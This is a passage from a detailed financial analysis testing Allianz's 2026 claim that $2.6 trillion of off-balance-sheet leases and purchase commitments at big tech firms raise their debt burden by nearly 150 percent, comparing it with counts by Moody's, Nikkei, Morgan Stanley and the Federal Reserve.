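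The amounts for the other four firms are harder to determine. 9fin counted purchase and supply commitments at Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX but did not give separate amounts. According to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), the bank Morgan Stanley found $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and the chipmaker Broadcom, including $707 billion at Alphabet. If Morgan Stanley used the amounts in the table for Meta and Microsoft, about $450 billion remains for Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and Broadcom together.

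### Chips, memory and networking gear

Companies order hardware in two main ways. A purchase order is for a stated quantity, usually for delivery within months. A long-term supply agreement reserves part of a supplier's future output, often for several years. Alphabet uses these agreements to secure production capacity for data-center equipment and components, and expects them to generally run through 2030.

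The cost of canceling varies by contract, and Alphabet's total allows for some of this. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet counted open purchase orders and, for certain agreements, only the part it could not cancel or the minimum fee for canceling. If Alphabet could leave a $10 billion agreement by paying $1 billion, its total might include only the $1 billion. Where prices or quantities varied, Alphabet counted only the minimum.

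Buyers normally pay for hardware soon after delivery, so only a small part of this spending is a recorded liability at any time. In June 2026 Alphabet owed $16.2 billion for property and equipment it had already received, about 2 percent of the $811 billion it had promised to spend.

### Alphabet's jump to $707 billion

Axios, citing Morgan Stanley, reported that Alphabet's purchase commitments rose to $707 billion in the latest quarter "from $72.5 billion in all of 2025". Both amounts are in Alphabet's filings, but they measure different things.

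The $707.0 billion comes from the notes to the accounts and covers only contracts with more than a year left to run. The $72.5 billion comes from management's discussion of the cash the company will need and also includes short-term orders. It is the amount outstanding on June 30, 2025, not a total for the year. The $707.0 billion has no earlier equivalent, because Alphabet's note for the end of 2025 listed only $7.7 billion of content licenses.

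The broader measure is available for both years. In the table below, the first amount is from Alphabet (2025) and the March 2026 amount is from Alphabet (2026).

| Date | Total | Due within a year | Due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | $72.5 billion | $51.0 billion | $21.5 billion |
| December 31, 2025 | $149.1 billion | $113.0 billion | $36.1 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | $332.4 billion | $138.0 billion | $194.4 billion |
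| June 30, 2026 | $811.0 billion | $200.7 billion | $610.3 billion |

On a consistent basis, Alphabet's commitments rose elevenfold, by $738.5 billion, so the comparison that Axios reported understates the growth. About four-fifths of the increase was in payments due after more than a year, which suggests that Alphabet mainly signed longer contracts rather than placing more short-term orders. Alphabet changed its description of the total slightly over the year, so a small part of the increase could come from the way it counts.

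Allianz's total rose by about $2,027 billion over roughly the same period. Alphabet's purchases could explain 36 percent of that rise if Allianz used the broader measure in both years, or 31 percent if it used $707 billion for 2026. Leases that had not yet started at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet grew by another $524 billion. Those leases and Alphabet's purchases, using the broader measure, could account for about 62 percent of the rise.

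Allianz very likely counted Alphabet's supply agreements, although its web page doesn't mention them. Morgan Stanley put the hyperscalers' leases that had not yet started at $1.1 trillion, and adding Meta's and Microsoft's purchase commitments brings the total to about $1.64 trillion. Without Alphabet's purchases, Allianz would have needed another $960 billion from other contracts to reach $2.6 trillion. Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia could have accounted for at most about $450 billion of that, which would leave an implausible $500 billion or so for Apple and SpaceX.

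The result also depends on the date of the count. Alphabet added $479 billion in commitments in the second quarter of 2026. If Allianz had used the March filing, Alphabet's purchase commitments would have accounted for only 13 percent of a rise as large as the one Allianz reported.

Much of the $707 billion looks like investment that Alphabet would have made anyway but has now promised. It would average about $157 billion a year if spread evenly to the end of 2030. S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet planned $195 billion to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, with around 60 percent of it, or about $120 billion, going to servers. Alphabet expects its capital spending to rise again in 2027.

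An analyst who forecasts this spending and also adds the commitments to debt would count much of the same cost twice.

### Computing capacity from other providers

With a capacity commitment, a company promises to pay a cloud provider for a set amount of computing power over several years. The provider supplies the building, chips and electricity. The company can expand faster than it could by building its own data centers, but the price includes the provider's profit as well as its costs.

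Meta seems to be a particularly large buyer, with $349.3 billion of non-cancelable commitments. These are mostly for third-party cloud capacity, servers, networks, data centers and consumer hardware. Meta doesn't say how much is for cloud capacity. About $214 billion, or 61 percent of the total, falls due after 2027.

Alphabet both buys and sells computing capacity. S&P Global reported that Alphabet could not meet demand with its own capacity, so it was adding more expensive capacity from other cloud companies, which would reduce its profit margins in the third quarter. The $5.8 billion short-term lease that Alphabet signed in June starts that quarter, so it may be one of these deals.

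Similar contracts can end up in different parts of a count. Accountants generally treat a contract as a lease if the customer controls specific servers for an agreed period, and as a service if the provider can use whichever machines it likes. The customer may pay the same amount for the same computing power either way, but only a lease can later be recorded as a lease liability. Customers normally record payments for a service as an expense as they use it.

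Some promises to buy capacity depend on what happens to demand. In *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article, the finance scholar Stefan Hepp described a $6.3 billion deal between Nvidia and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 that, through early 2032, it would buy capacity CoreWeave can't sell. If CoreWeave finds enough customers, Nvidia may pay nothing. If demand collapses, Nvidia may owe most of the $6.3 billion while its own chip sales are also weak. The full amount probably overstates what Nvidia will pay, but a lender worried about an AI downturn should consider it.

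Hepp also warned lenders to capacity providers that a ten-year contract gives little protection if the customer can cancel after 90 days. The same logic applies to the customer's debt, because that customer has committed to only about 90 days of payments, whatever the contract's headline value.

### Electricity

Alphabet's energy agreements last two to 26 years, with obligations through 2054. They generally have take-or-pay terms, so Alphabet must pay for a minimum quantity of energy even if it uses less. They also carry what Alphabet calls "substantive termination fees".

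Alphabet doesn't publish a separate total for its energy payments. It said that supply agreements made up the "significant majority" of the $707 billion, so energy must be a much smaller part. At the end of 2025, all of its purchase commitments due after more than a year came to $36.1 billion. That total also included content licenses, so the energy payments in it were less than that, although they may have grown since.

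The published amounts also leave out many power agreements. Alphabet regularly signs non-cancelable contracts to buy whatever a plant generates, with no minimum payment. Suppose a wind farm is expected to produce a million megawatt-hours a year, and a company agrees to buy all its output for 15 years at $60 per megawatt-hour. The company will probably pay about $900 million, but the contract would add nothing to a total like Alphabet's because the output isn't guaranteed.

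Other power deals appear elsewhere in the accounts. In January 2026 Alphabet signed one that it expects to treat as a lease, with payments of $9.9 billion between 2027 and 2047. If the project doesn't meet certain conditions, Alphabet will instead pay about $3.5 billion and take over the generating equipment. It has also guaranteed up to $7.6 billion to help energy suppliers order equipment with long delivery times.

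An estimate based on filings probably understates what the companies will spend on electricity. Electricity contracts missing from the filings probably wouldn't change the $2.6 trillion much, since they are likely to be small next to Alphabet's hardware orders.

### Do these contracts "behave like debt"?

Allianz claims that all the commitments "behave like debt but aren't yet recognized as such". The best argument for this is that the companies would still owe payments for data centers, energy and computing power even if AI revenue disappointed, a point Analist.nl attributed to Allianz Trade. A company with $50 billion of non-cancelable bills next year has $50 billion less to repay its bondholders, whether it owes the money to a bank or a chip supplier.

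Morgan Stanley's analysts noted that suppliers and data-center developers can use creditworthy technology firms' purchase commitments to get loans before those firms have paid anything. If a large buyer then backed out, its suppliers could struggle to repay their lenders, which makes it harder to treat the contracts as plans that the parties can easily abandon.

The main argument against treating these contracts as debt is that a bond issuer has already received the lender's money, while a chip buyer hasn't yet received the chips. The buyer generally doesn't have to pay unless the supplier delivers, and it then gets equipment that can earn revenue.

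When a buyer defaults, a supplier can usually claim less than a lender could. If a company cancels a $10 billion order for memory chips and the supplier resells them for $7 billion, US sales law usually lets the supplier claim the $3 billion shortfall plus some costs. A lender owed $10 billion on a bond can claim the full amount. Counting the whole order as debt would therefore exaggerate what the supplier could claim.

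How much this helps depends on what the company has bought:

- Memory and standard networking gear have many potential buyers, although prices would probably fall if several AI companies canceled at once.
- Custom chips may have no other buyer, in which case the supplier might be able to claim close to the full price.
- Electricity is useful outside AI, so a company with too much may be able to resell some of it, depending on its contract and the local market.
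- Computing capacity is probably the hardest to resell in a downturn. An unused hour of computing can't be stored, and other companies would be trying to get rid of theirs too.

Alphabet warned in its March 2026 report that if customers or partners failed to meet their obligations, it might be left with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

A company can also defer deliveries or renegotiate, as Axios pointed out. Suppliers often have reason to agree because they want to sell to the same customer again. But a supplier that has built a factory for one buyer is less able to make concessions, and the buyer may have to pay for the delay.

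The word "yet" in Allianz's claim is also misleading. It fits leases that haven't started, but orders for hardware, computing services and electricity generally become short-term bills rather than long-term debt, unless the buyer borrows to pay them.

Alphabet doesn't have to rely entirely on borrowing. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $84.9 billion, slightly more than the $80.6 billion it spent on property and equipment. It issued $51.8 billion of bonds but also raised about $49.5 billion from common and preferred stock. At the end of June, it held $242.5 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than the $200.7 billion of purchase commitments due within a year.

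Alphabet also has customer contracts that should help it pay for its commitments. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put its cloud backlog, or signed sales it has yet to deliver, at $514 billion. Some of that money is less certain, because Alphabet may be funding some of its own sales. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI developer Anthropic had committed to buy at least five gigawatts of computing capacity as part of an arrangement in which Alphabet had invested $13.3 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $30 billion more. A slump in AI could hurt both Anthropic and the value of Alphabet's investment.

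MBI Deep Dives thought the commitments looked manageable when spread over the years they fall due, and saw little reason for shareholders to worry unless AI investments "spectacularly disappoint". That is reasonable for shareholders who already expect AI to succeed. Lenders gain little if it does, so the possibility that AI investments disappoint matters more to them.

Allianz is right that these contracts will use up cash, but adding their full value to debt overstates what the companies owe. A better measure would be how much a company would lose if it no longer needed the goods or services. That could be nearly the full value of a non-cancelable computing contract, but might be a small fraction of an order for standard memory chips. Companies don't publish enough about their contracts for outsiders to calculate this loss, which may be why analysts use the full amounts.

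Ordinary supply orders have the weakest case for being counted as debt. Apple was ordering phone components months ahead long before the AI boom, and it pays for them largely by selling phones. Nvidia has to order chips from manufacturers before it can deliver them to customers. Such orders can cause losses if demand suddenly falls, but they are a normal part of manufacturing. Counting them as debt would make a manufacturer look riskier every time its sales grew.

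### Counting the same money twice

Adding up commitments across companies can also count the same spending more than once when the companies buy from one another. Suppose Meta promises Oracle $10 billion for computing capacity. To provide it, Oracle signs a $5 billion lease with a property developer and orders $3 billion of chips from Nvidia.

The three commitments add up to $18 billion. But Oracle can use Meta's $10 billion to pay the developer and Nvidia, and keep the remaining $2 billion. Only the $5 billion owed to the developer goes outside the group of eight firms. If Allianz added up all three contracts, it would report more than three times what the group owes outsiders.

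Hepp similarly noted that a single contract can be backlog for the provider, evidence of future income for the provider's lender, and a purchase commitment for the customer.

The full amounts are still right for judging each company separately. Oracle would have to pay the developer even if Meta defaulted, and Meta owes Oracle $10 billion regardless of how Oracle spends it. Double counting therefore inflates the $2.6 trillion total more than it distorts any one firm's debt burden. But an analyst who adds Oracle's lease to its debt should also consider the $10 billion Meta has promised Oracle.

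The companies don't disclose enough about their suppliers to show how much of the $2.6 trillion overlaps because they buy from one another. Alphabet's supply agreements probably add little to the overlap, since much of the money is likely to go to memory and component makers outside the group, such as Micron. Meta's cloud contracts could add more, although some may be with specialist providers like CoreWeave. Even if half of Meta's $349.3 billion went to other firms in the group, that would be about $175 billion, or 7 percent of Allianz's total.

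## Why do other 2026 counts give different totals?

In the second half of 2026, at least eight other organizations added up big tech firms' off-balance-sheet commitments, with totals ranging from $1.65 trillion to more than $3.5 trillion. The lowest total is low mainly because it came out before most second-quarter reports, and the companies' commitments grew by roughly $1 trillion in that quarter. The remaining differences come mostly from which firms and contracts each analyst included. Several counts of the five hyperscalers' lease and purchase commitments in mid-2026 are within about 5 percent of Allianz's $2.6 trillion.

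Nikkei published the first of these counts on July 21, in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026). Peter Rudegeair and Peter Santilli published a count in the Wall Street Journal in August, according to FlowingData's *Trillions of dollars in AI spending not in the balance sheet yet*. Morgan Stanley's total comes from a Chinese news summary of its research note, 金融界's *大摩：AI相关表外承诺规模突破3万亿美元* (2026), and Axios reported how much of that total was leases and purchases. All-Weather Media covered Moody's September count, and the research firm MacroMicro made a wider count.

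The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, first examined the subject closely in November and found more than $3 trillion at seven firms, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Count | Published in 2026 | Firms | Reporting date | Contracts | Discounted? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | July | Five hyperscalers | Mostly March; Oracle, May | Leases, purchases | Not stated | $1.65 trillion |
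| Wall Street Journal | August | Hyperscalers, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, SpaceX | Latest filings in August | Leases, purchases | No, for leases | About $3 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | August | Hyperscalers, Nvidia, Broadcom | Latest filings in August | Leases, purchases, guarantees, other support | No, for hyperscalers | $3.1 trillion |
| KBRA | August | Hyperscalers, Nvidia, Broadcom | Not stated | Leases, purchases, construction, capacity, guarantees | Apparently not | $3.2 trillion |
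| 9fin | August | Hyperscalers, Nvidia, SpaceX | Latest results in August | Leases, unconditional purchases | No, for leases | $2.7 trillion |
| MacroMicro | About September | "Big Tech" | Filings to late August | Leases, purchases, guarantees, stakes in AI startups | Not stated | Over $3.5 trillion |
| Allianz | September | Eight, or possibly five | Mid-2026 | Probably leases, purchases, capacity, power | Not stated | $2.6 trillion |
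| Moody's | September | Five hyperscalers | Probably June | Leases, purchases, guarantees | Not stated | $2.8 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | November | Hyperscalers, Nvidia, Broadcom | Second quarter | Leases, take-or-pay contracts, guarantees | No | Over $3 trillion |

### What changed in the second quarter

When Nikkei published its count, Oracle was the only one of the five hyperscalers that had reported figures as recent as those in the later counts. Yamada warned that the total might increase once the other four reported. Two months later, Moody's put the total for the same five companies at $2.8 trillion, $1.15 trillion more than Nikkei had.

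Guarantees made up $137 billion of the Moody's total, and Nikkei may not have counted them. That leaves about $1 trillion to explain, and Alphabet and Meta could account for two-thirds of it. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by $479 billion in the quarter. Nikkei put Meta's off-balance-sheet debt at about $420 billion, but Meta's uncommenced leases and other contractual commitments came to $628 billion at the end of June. The two-thirds estimate assumes Nikkei used the same broad measures, which is uncertain because its data included some estimates.

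Figures for earlier dates suggest that Allianz has the growth roughly right. All-Weather Media's amounts for the previous year, from the same Moody's report, add up to $1.24 trillion, and the lease part matches what Moody's had published for the end of 2025. If Allianz's total grew at a constant percentage rate from $573 billion in mid-2025 to $2.6 trillion a year later, it would have been about $1.22 trillion at the end of 2025, close to that sum.

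Allianz's starting figure of $573 billion looks a little low. KBRA counted $575 billion at the end of 2024, six months earlier. KBRA's total should be higher than a count of five firms' leases and purchases, because it included Nvidia, Broadcom and guarantees. But commitments were growing fast in early 2025, so Allianz may have missed some of the contracts at its starting date. If it did, the true increase was less than 4.5-fold.

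### Purchases make the biggest difference

Whether to include purchase commitments affects most of these totals more than any other choice. Moody's counted $1.57 trillion of these commitments in September. Without them, its $2.8 trillion total would fall to about $1.2 trillion. Its February figure of $662 billion covered only leases.

Moody's also published a total of $1.2 trillion in the summer, according to *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026). More than $820 billion of that was for data centers still under construction, which leaves at most about $400 billion for everything else. But in September Moody's put purchase commitments alone at $528 billion for the previous year. The summer count must have left out many purchases, so the jump from $1.2 trillion to $2.8 trillion in a few months is partly due to a wider definition.

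Morgan Stanley's total also rose sharply. GMT8 Press reported an earlier count by the bank of $1.8 trillion, compared with $3.1 trillion in August.

All the counts in the table include purchases, but not the same ones. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the Federal Reserve's total from the seven companies' filings and found $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts. Morgan Stanley had $1.7 trillion for the same companies. Part of the difference may be due to Nvidia, which reported its results for the quarter to July after Morgan Stanley published its note. Analysts also have to choose between Alphabet's two totals, which are $104 billion apart. 9fin counted only unconditional purchases, which may exclude orders that other analysts counted.

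### Five firms, seven or nine

Morgan Stanley found more than $2.7 trillion of commitments at the five hyperscalers and more than $3.1 trillion with Nvidia and Broadcom included, so the two chip companies account for about $400 billion. In Cape Fear's reconstruction, Nvidia alone had $279 billion of supply and capacity contracts.

Adding chip companies may make a count more complete, but it also increases double counting. The seven-firm totals include both Microsoft's orders for Nvidia chips and Nvidia's orders for components for those chips.

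These differences help show whether Allianz's $2.6 trillion covers five firms or eight. Subtracting guarantees from the Moody's total leaves about $2.66 trillion of leases and purchases at the five hyperscalers. The Wall Street Journal counted $2.4 trillion at the four largest cloud companies, according to MacroMicro. Adding the $273 billion that Nikkei found at Oracle gives a similar total of $2.67 trillion.

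Both results are within about 3 percent of Allianz's total. If Allianz had also included Nvidia's $279 billion, its total should have been more than $2.9 trillion even before counting Apple and SpaceX. This supports the Dutch article, which attributed the commitments to the five hyperscalers.

9fin's total is evidence against the five-firm explanation, because it included Nvidia and SpaceX and still came to only $2.7 trillion. If Allianz was equally strict about which purchases it counted, it could have reached $2.6 trillion for all eight firms. The five-firm explanation still seems more likely, because it also fits the low starting figure of $573 billion.

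### Guarantees, discounting and judgment

Guarantees matter less to the totals. Cape Fear found $115 billion of them at the seven firms, about 4 percent of its $3.18 trillion, even though it counted each at its maximum. Moody's found $137 billion at only five firms. They probably define guarantees differently or used different dates. Either way, removing guarantees would lower the total by at most about 5 percent.

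MacroMicro's $3.5 trillion is higher partly because it covers more kinds of support. According to an AI-written summary on its site, leases and purchases make up about 85 percent of the total, or roughly $3 trillion. Most of the rest is risk the companies take on through special-purpose vehicles and guarantees of buildings' value, and a small part is investment in AI startups. Without those items, MacroMicro's count is close to the Journal's.

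Discounting probably explains little of the differences between the totals, since none of the analysts is known to have discounted the commitments. It would lower every total, though. Reducing $1.1 trillion of leases by the 20 to 37 percent discussed earlier would remove $220 billion to $410 billion. Purchase commitments would shrink by a smaller percentage because many fall due sooner.

Even analysts who choose the same firms, contracts and period get slightly different totals. Cape Fear's total is about $110 billion higher than the Federal Reserve's, which it estimated from a chart at about $3.07 trillion. Cape Fear counted about $140 billion more in leases and slightly less in other commitments, but the Fed didn't publish enough detail to show why. A gap of 3 or 4 percent seems to be normal for this kind of work, so the difference between Allianz's $2.6 trillion and 9fin's $2.7 trillion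 doesn't mean much.

### After the third-quarter filings

The Fed's November report used data up to October 28, but its chart of off-balance-sheet commitments stops at the second quarter. The available third-quarter figures suggest that the total kept rising. In November, Second Order estimated that the five hyperscalers had $1.3 trillion of leases that had not yet started, about $200 billion more than the lease figure implied by Moody's September total. If purchase commitments stayed at $1.57 trillion, the five companies' leases and purchase commitments would total about $2.9 trillion.

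Guarantees may have grown faster. On August 17, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at an Ohio data-center campus that SB Energy is developing. Nvidia would pay if a tenant became insolvent or missed its payments, and the maximum guaranteed amount declines over 20 years. Cape Fear Advisors found that this contract alone would nearly double its total for guarantees, to $220 billion. Alphabet's guarantees of data-center payments also grew by about 10 percent in the third quarter.

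A full count for the third quarter will also need Nvidia's own filing, which was due by December 4.

### What the agreement proves

The counts rest largely on the same company filings, so their agreement is good evidence that Allianz and the other analysts added up the disclosed amounts without large errors, but much weaker evidence that those amounts are complete. If a company doesn't publish the cost of a lease's renewal years, for example, every analyst who relies on its filings will miss it.

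Even where the analysts agree on the sum, it may not be debt, and they describe it very differently. Nikkei called the commitments "hidden debt", and Allianz wrote that they "behave like debt". The Federal Reserve warned that its undiscounted total was "not directly comparable" with debt on the balance sheet. Fed Governor Michael Barr called it a "potential maximum nominal value", according to Lichtenberg.

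KBRA recommended analyzing debt-like obligations, operating and capacity commitments, and guarantees separately. This seems like the most useful approach for a lender, because a non-cancelable lease and a guarantee that may never pay out can have the same face value but very different chances of costing the company money.

Rating agencies can disagree even about a single project. According to the debt-market publication IFR, S&P took a different view from Moody's of the financing of Meta's Louisiana campus, although S&P said that a site so important to Meta's business would normally be a reason to put the liabilities on Meta's balance sheet. The company that borrowed for the campus had hired S&P to analyze the deal, which is some reason for caution about S&P's view. But both agencies were looking at the same contracts, so adding up the figures more carefully would not settle their disagreement.

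Morgan Stanley also found that the hyperscalers' $2.7 trillion of commitments equaled about three years of their current operating cash flow, according to 金融界. The bank expected them to spend more than $1.2 trillion in cash on investment in 2027, against about $1 trillion of cash flow. Comparing commitments with cash flow avoids the question of whether an order for chips is debt, but the comparison still depends on when the payments fall due.

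Analysts who compare the commitments with debt also have to decide what counts as recorded debt. According to Axios, Morgan Stanley put recorded debt and lease obligations at $770 billion for its seven companies. Nikkei put recorded debt at about $1.35 trillion for only five, so it must have included more kinds of liability. The off-balance-sheet commitments were about four times recorded debt on Morgan Stanley's figures, but only 1.2 times on Nikkei's. Morgan Stanley's larger count of commitments accounts for less than half of that difference.

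## How does the count produce a debt burden nearly 150 percent above reported figures?

The percentage is the commitments Allianz added divided by the debt the companies already report, so an increase of 150 percent makes the debt burden 2.5 times the reported figure. Allianz probably added mostly data-center leases that have not started, since adding the full $2.6 trillion would have raised the firms' debt by more than 300 percent.

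### Two ways to average

For a single company, the formula is

increase = commitments added / reported debt × 100 percent.

A company with $100 billion of reported debt and $150 billion of commitments has a debt burden of $250 billion, 150 percent more than its reported debt.

With several companies, the answer also depends on the method of averaging. Take two invented firms:

| | Reported debt | Commitments added | Increase |
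|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $20 billion | $60 billion | 300% |
| Firm B | $180 billion | $18 billion | 10% |
| Simple average of the two | | | 155% |
| Both firms pooled | $200 billion | $78 billion | 39% |

The simple average gives both firms equal weight, even though Firm B has nine times as much debt. The pooled figure treats them as one company. Pooling can also give the higher number, if the firm with the most debt has the most commitments relative to its debt.

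Allianz describes the increase of nearly 150 percent as an average but doesn't say what kind. It also says the debt burdens of Microsoft and Meta roughly quadruple, which is an increase of about 300 percent each. If the figure is a simple average, the increases at the eight firms must add up to about 1,200 percentage points. Microsoft and Meta would account for about 600 of those, so the other six firms would have to average about 100 percent.

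### How much the companies already owe

Reported debt can mean only bonds and loans, or it can include liabilities for leases that have started. The choice matters a lot for Microsoft, which had $40.3 billion of bonds and $88.5 billion of lease liabilities in June 2026. It matters much less for Alphabet, which had long-term debt of $98.2 billion and long-term operating lease liabilities of $14.6 billion.

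The best available total for a similar group is Morgan Stanley's $770 billion, reported by Axios, although that figure covers Broadcom instead of Apple and SpaceX.

| Mid-2026 | Borrowing | Lease liabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $40.3 billion | $88.5 billion | $128.8 billion |
| Alphabet | $98.2 billion | $14.6 billion | $112.8 billion |
| Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and Broadcom | Not separated | Not separated | About $530 billion |
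| All seven | Not separated | Not separated | About $770 billion |

The third row is Morgan Stanley's estimate minus the first two rows. Alphabet's amounts exclude anything due within a year, so the third row is slightly too high.

### The $2.6 trillion is too large

Adding $2.6 trillion of commitments to $770 billion of reported debt would increase it by 338 percent. The increase would be 150 percent only if the eight firms reported about $1.73 trillion of debt. Apple and SpaceX would then have to owe at least $960 billion between them, more than all seven companies in Morgan Stanley's estimate combined.

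Leases alone come much closer to the figure of nearly 150 percent. Morgan Stanley found $1.1 trillion of hyperscaler leases that had not begun, equal to 143 percent of the $770 billion. That percentage is higher than the 113 percent Moody's found for the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, as expected after six months of rapid growth in leases.

The 143 percent is approximate because the sets of firms differ. If swapping Broadcom for Apple and SpaceX added $100 billion of debt and no leases, the lease figure would fall from 143 to 126 percent. The figure for the full $2.6 trillion would still be about 300 percent.

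*AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*, from Tom's Hardware, cites Nikkei's finding of $1.35 trillion of recorded debt at five companies, which seems to offer a way to reconcile the $2.6 trillion count with the 150 percent increase. Adding $2.6 trillion to that recorded debt would increase it by 193 percent. If Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX had another $380 billion of debt between them, the increase would be 150 percent.

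But that total probably includes more than borrowing and leases. Yamada said Meta's $420 billion of off-balance-sheet debt was nearly triple its recorded debt, which puts the recorded amount at a little over $140 billion. Subtracting that and the table's amounts for Microsoft and Alphabet from the total leaves about $970 billion that Amazon and Oracle would have to owe. Nikkei may have used something closer to total liabilities, which were $316.0 billion at Microsoft and $281.5 billion at Alphabet in June.

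Total liabilities are a poor measure of debt. Microsoft's include $75.7 billion that customers have paid in advance for software and services, an obligation it normally meets by providing them. Total liabilities also can't explain the fourfold multiple Allianz gives for Microsoft. Even if Allianz had added all of Microsoft's uncommenced leases, purchase commitments and construction contracts, the total would have been only 2.8 times Microsoft's liabilities.

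### What makes Microsoft's debt burden quadruple?

Microsoft publishes enough detail to test several combinations. Each number below is the new debt burden divided by reported debt, so a result near 4 matches Allianz's description.

| Commitments added | Bonds only ($40.3 billion) | Bonds and finance leases ($106.9 billion) | Bonds and all leases ($128.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommenced leases, $329.1 billion | 9.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
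| Those leases and purchases due after June 2027, $354.2 billion | 9.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Those leases and all purchases, $523.2 billion | 14.0 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Leases, purchases and construction, $557.7 billion | 14.8 | 6.2 | 5.3 |

Allianz must have included at least some lease liabilities in reported debt, because if it had counted only bonds, even the smallest count of commitments would multiply Microsoft's debt by nine. With lease liabilities included, uncommenced leases multiply the debt by 3.6 to 4.1.

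Adding long-term purchases barely changes the result, because $169.0 billion of Microsoft's $194.1 billion in purchase commitments is due within a year. So Allianz could have included long-term computing and power agreements, as its web page suggests, as long as it left out most short-term orders.

Discounting makes the Microsoft test less decisive, because a broad count at present value could also pass it. If Allianz reduced the leases by 20 to 37 percent, the range discussed earlier, and added all the purchases at full value, Microsoft's burden would be 4.1 to 4.6 times its bonds and leases.

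Meta's figures are less helpful. Its uncommenced leases were $279.0 billion in June, which would quadruple a reported debt of $93 billion. Its leases and other commitments together were $628.3 billion, which would quadruple a debt of $209 billion. Yamada implies a recorded debt between the two, at just over $140 billion. If Nikkei included other liabilities in that amount, Meta's borrowing and leases were lower than that and the narrower count fits better. But Meta may also have borrowed more in the second quarter.

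### Alphabet is the problem for a full count

Alphabet is the best test of whether the percentage includes purchase commitments, because its own are so large. Its $85.2 billion of leases that have not yet started would add about 76 percent to its $112.8 billion of debt and long-term lease liabilities. Including its $811.0 billion of purchase commitments as well would bring the increase to almost 800 percent, or about 700 percent with the narrower purchase figure of $707.0 billion.

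That is incompatible with a simple average of nearly 150 percent across the eight firms. The percentages for Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet would add up to at least 1,300, which would put the average above 160 percent even if the other five firms had no commitments. Oracle, one of those five, had $260 billion of leases.

Most of the supply agreements end by 2030, so discounting them to present value at 5 percent would reduce them by only about a tenth. The increase at Alphabet would still be more than 600 percent.

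Allianz illustrates the effect with two companies whose debt only quadrupled, which also suggests that its model did not multiply Alphabet's debt by eight or nine. If it had, Allianz would probably have used Alphabet as an example.

### Leases alone are slightly low on a simple average

The lease explanation fits the pooled increase well but has trouble fitting a simple average. Microsoft and Meta would contribute about 300 points each and Alphabet 76. Subtracting the $953 billion of leases at the other four hyperscalers from Morgan Stanley's $1.1 trillion leaves roughly $150 billion for Amazon.

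Suppose Amazon and Oracle each reported $200 billion of debt, including leases. Their uncommenced leases would then add about 75 percent to Amazon's debt and 130 percent to Oracle's. The increases at the five hyperscalers would total around 880 percentage points, an average of 176 percent across those five firms, or 110 percent across all eight if the other three added nothing. For the eight-firm average to reach 150 percent, the increases at Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX would have to total about 320 points.

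A firm with little debt could raise the average without having many leases. For example, $30 billion of commitments would add 300 percent to the debt burden of a firm with $10 billion of debt, and that increase would have the same weight in a simple average as Meta's. At least one of the eight firms has very little debt, since the lowest reported leverage in the study is 0.2 percent. A modest computing contract or lease at such a company could raise the average noticeably.

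### Which explanation is most likely?

Allianz most likely added up the firms' uncommenced leases, perhaps with some long-term computing and power agreements, and divided the total by debt that included existing leases. This would explain why Allianz equated "recognizing leases" with 150 percent of debt. It would also explain the "more than $1 trillion" on its web page, because 150 percent of $770 billion is about $1.16 trillion.

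Allianz may also have taken a simple average of the firms' percentage increases from the same contracts, if one of the firms with little debt had a large increase. Allianz is less likely to have used only discounted leases. At 20 to 37 percent below face value, the $1.1 trillion would raise pooled debt by only 90 to 114 percent, and Microsoft's burden would be at most 3.5 times its reported debt.

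The main evidence against all of these explanations is the Austrian press release, in which ACREDIA and Allianz Trade wrote that counting the commitments in full raises the debt burden by almost 150 percent on average. Allianz Trade also put the $2.6 trillion in the headline of its German release and described the true burden as almost 150 percent higher than previously visible.

The arithmetic works only if the eight firms owe far more than their borrowing and leases, and that doesn't fit Microsoft. A release from the insurers that presented the study would normally be strong evidence, but the press offices could easily have combined two correct numbers from different parts of the study without checking whether they covered the same contracts.

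If that is what happened, readers of the releases will underestimate how far the $2.6 trillion would raise the companies' debt. Counting all of it would make their combined burden more than four times the reported amount, compared with 2.5 times in the headline. Anyone who divides $2.6 trillion by 1.5 to estimate the companies' reported debt will get about twice the correct figure.

### A small debt makes a large percentage

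A high percentage can mean that a company had borrowed very little, not necessarily that it owes a lot. Microsoft's uncommenced leases equal 256 percent of its bonds and lease liabilities. If Microsoft borrowed another $100 billion and left the money in the bank, that figure would drop to 144 percent, even though the company would have the same leases and more debt.

Similarly, Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion six months later. Its current $85.2 billion of leases that have not yet started equals 87 percent of the later debt figure, but would have equaled 183 percent of the earlier one.

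The percentage will also tend to fall as leases start. Suppose a company has $100 billion of reported debt and $150 billion of uncommenced leases, and a third of the leases begin. Ignoring discounting, it now has $150 billion of reported debt and $100 billion still off the balance sheet. Adding the commitments now raises its debt by 67 percent instead of 150 percent, though it still owes $250 billion in total. Leases are already moving onto the balance sheet at Microsoft, whose finance lease liabilities grew from $46.2 billion to $66.6 billion in the year to June 2026.

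So a lower percentage next year would not necessarily be good news for lenders, who would also need to see the total in dollars.

### Subtracting cash

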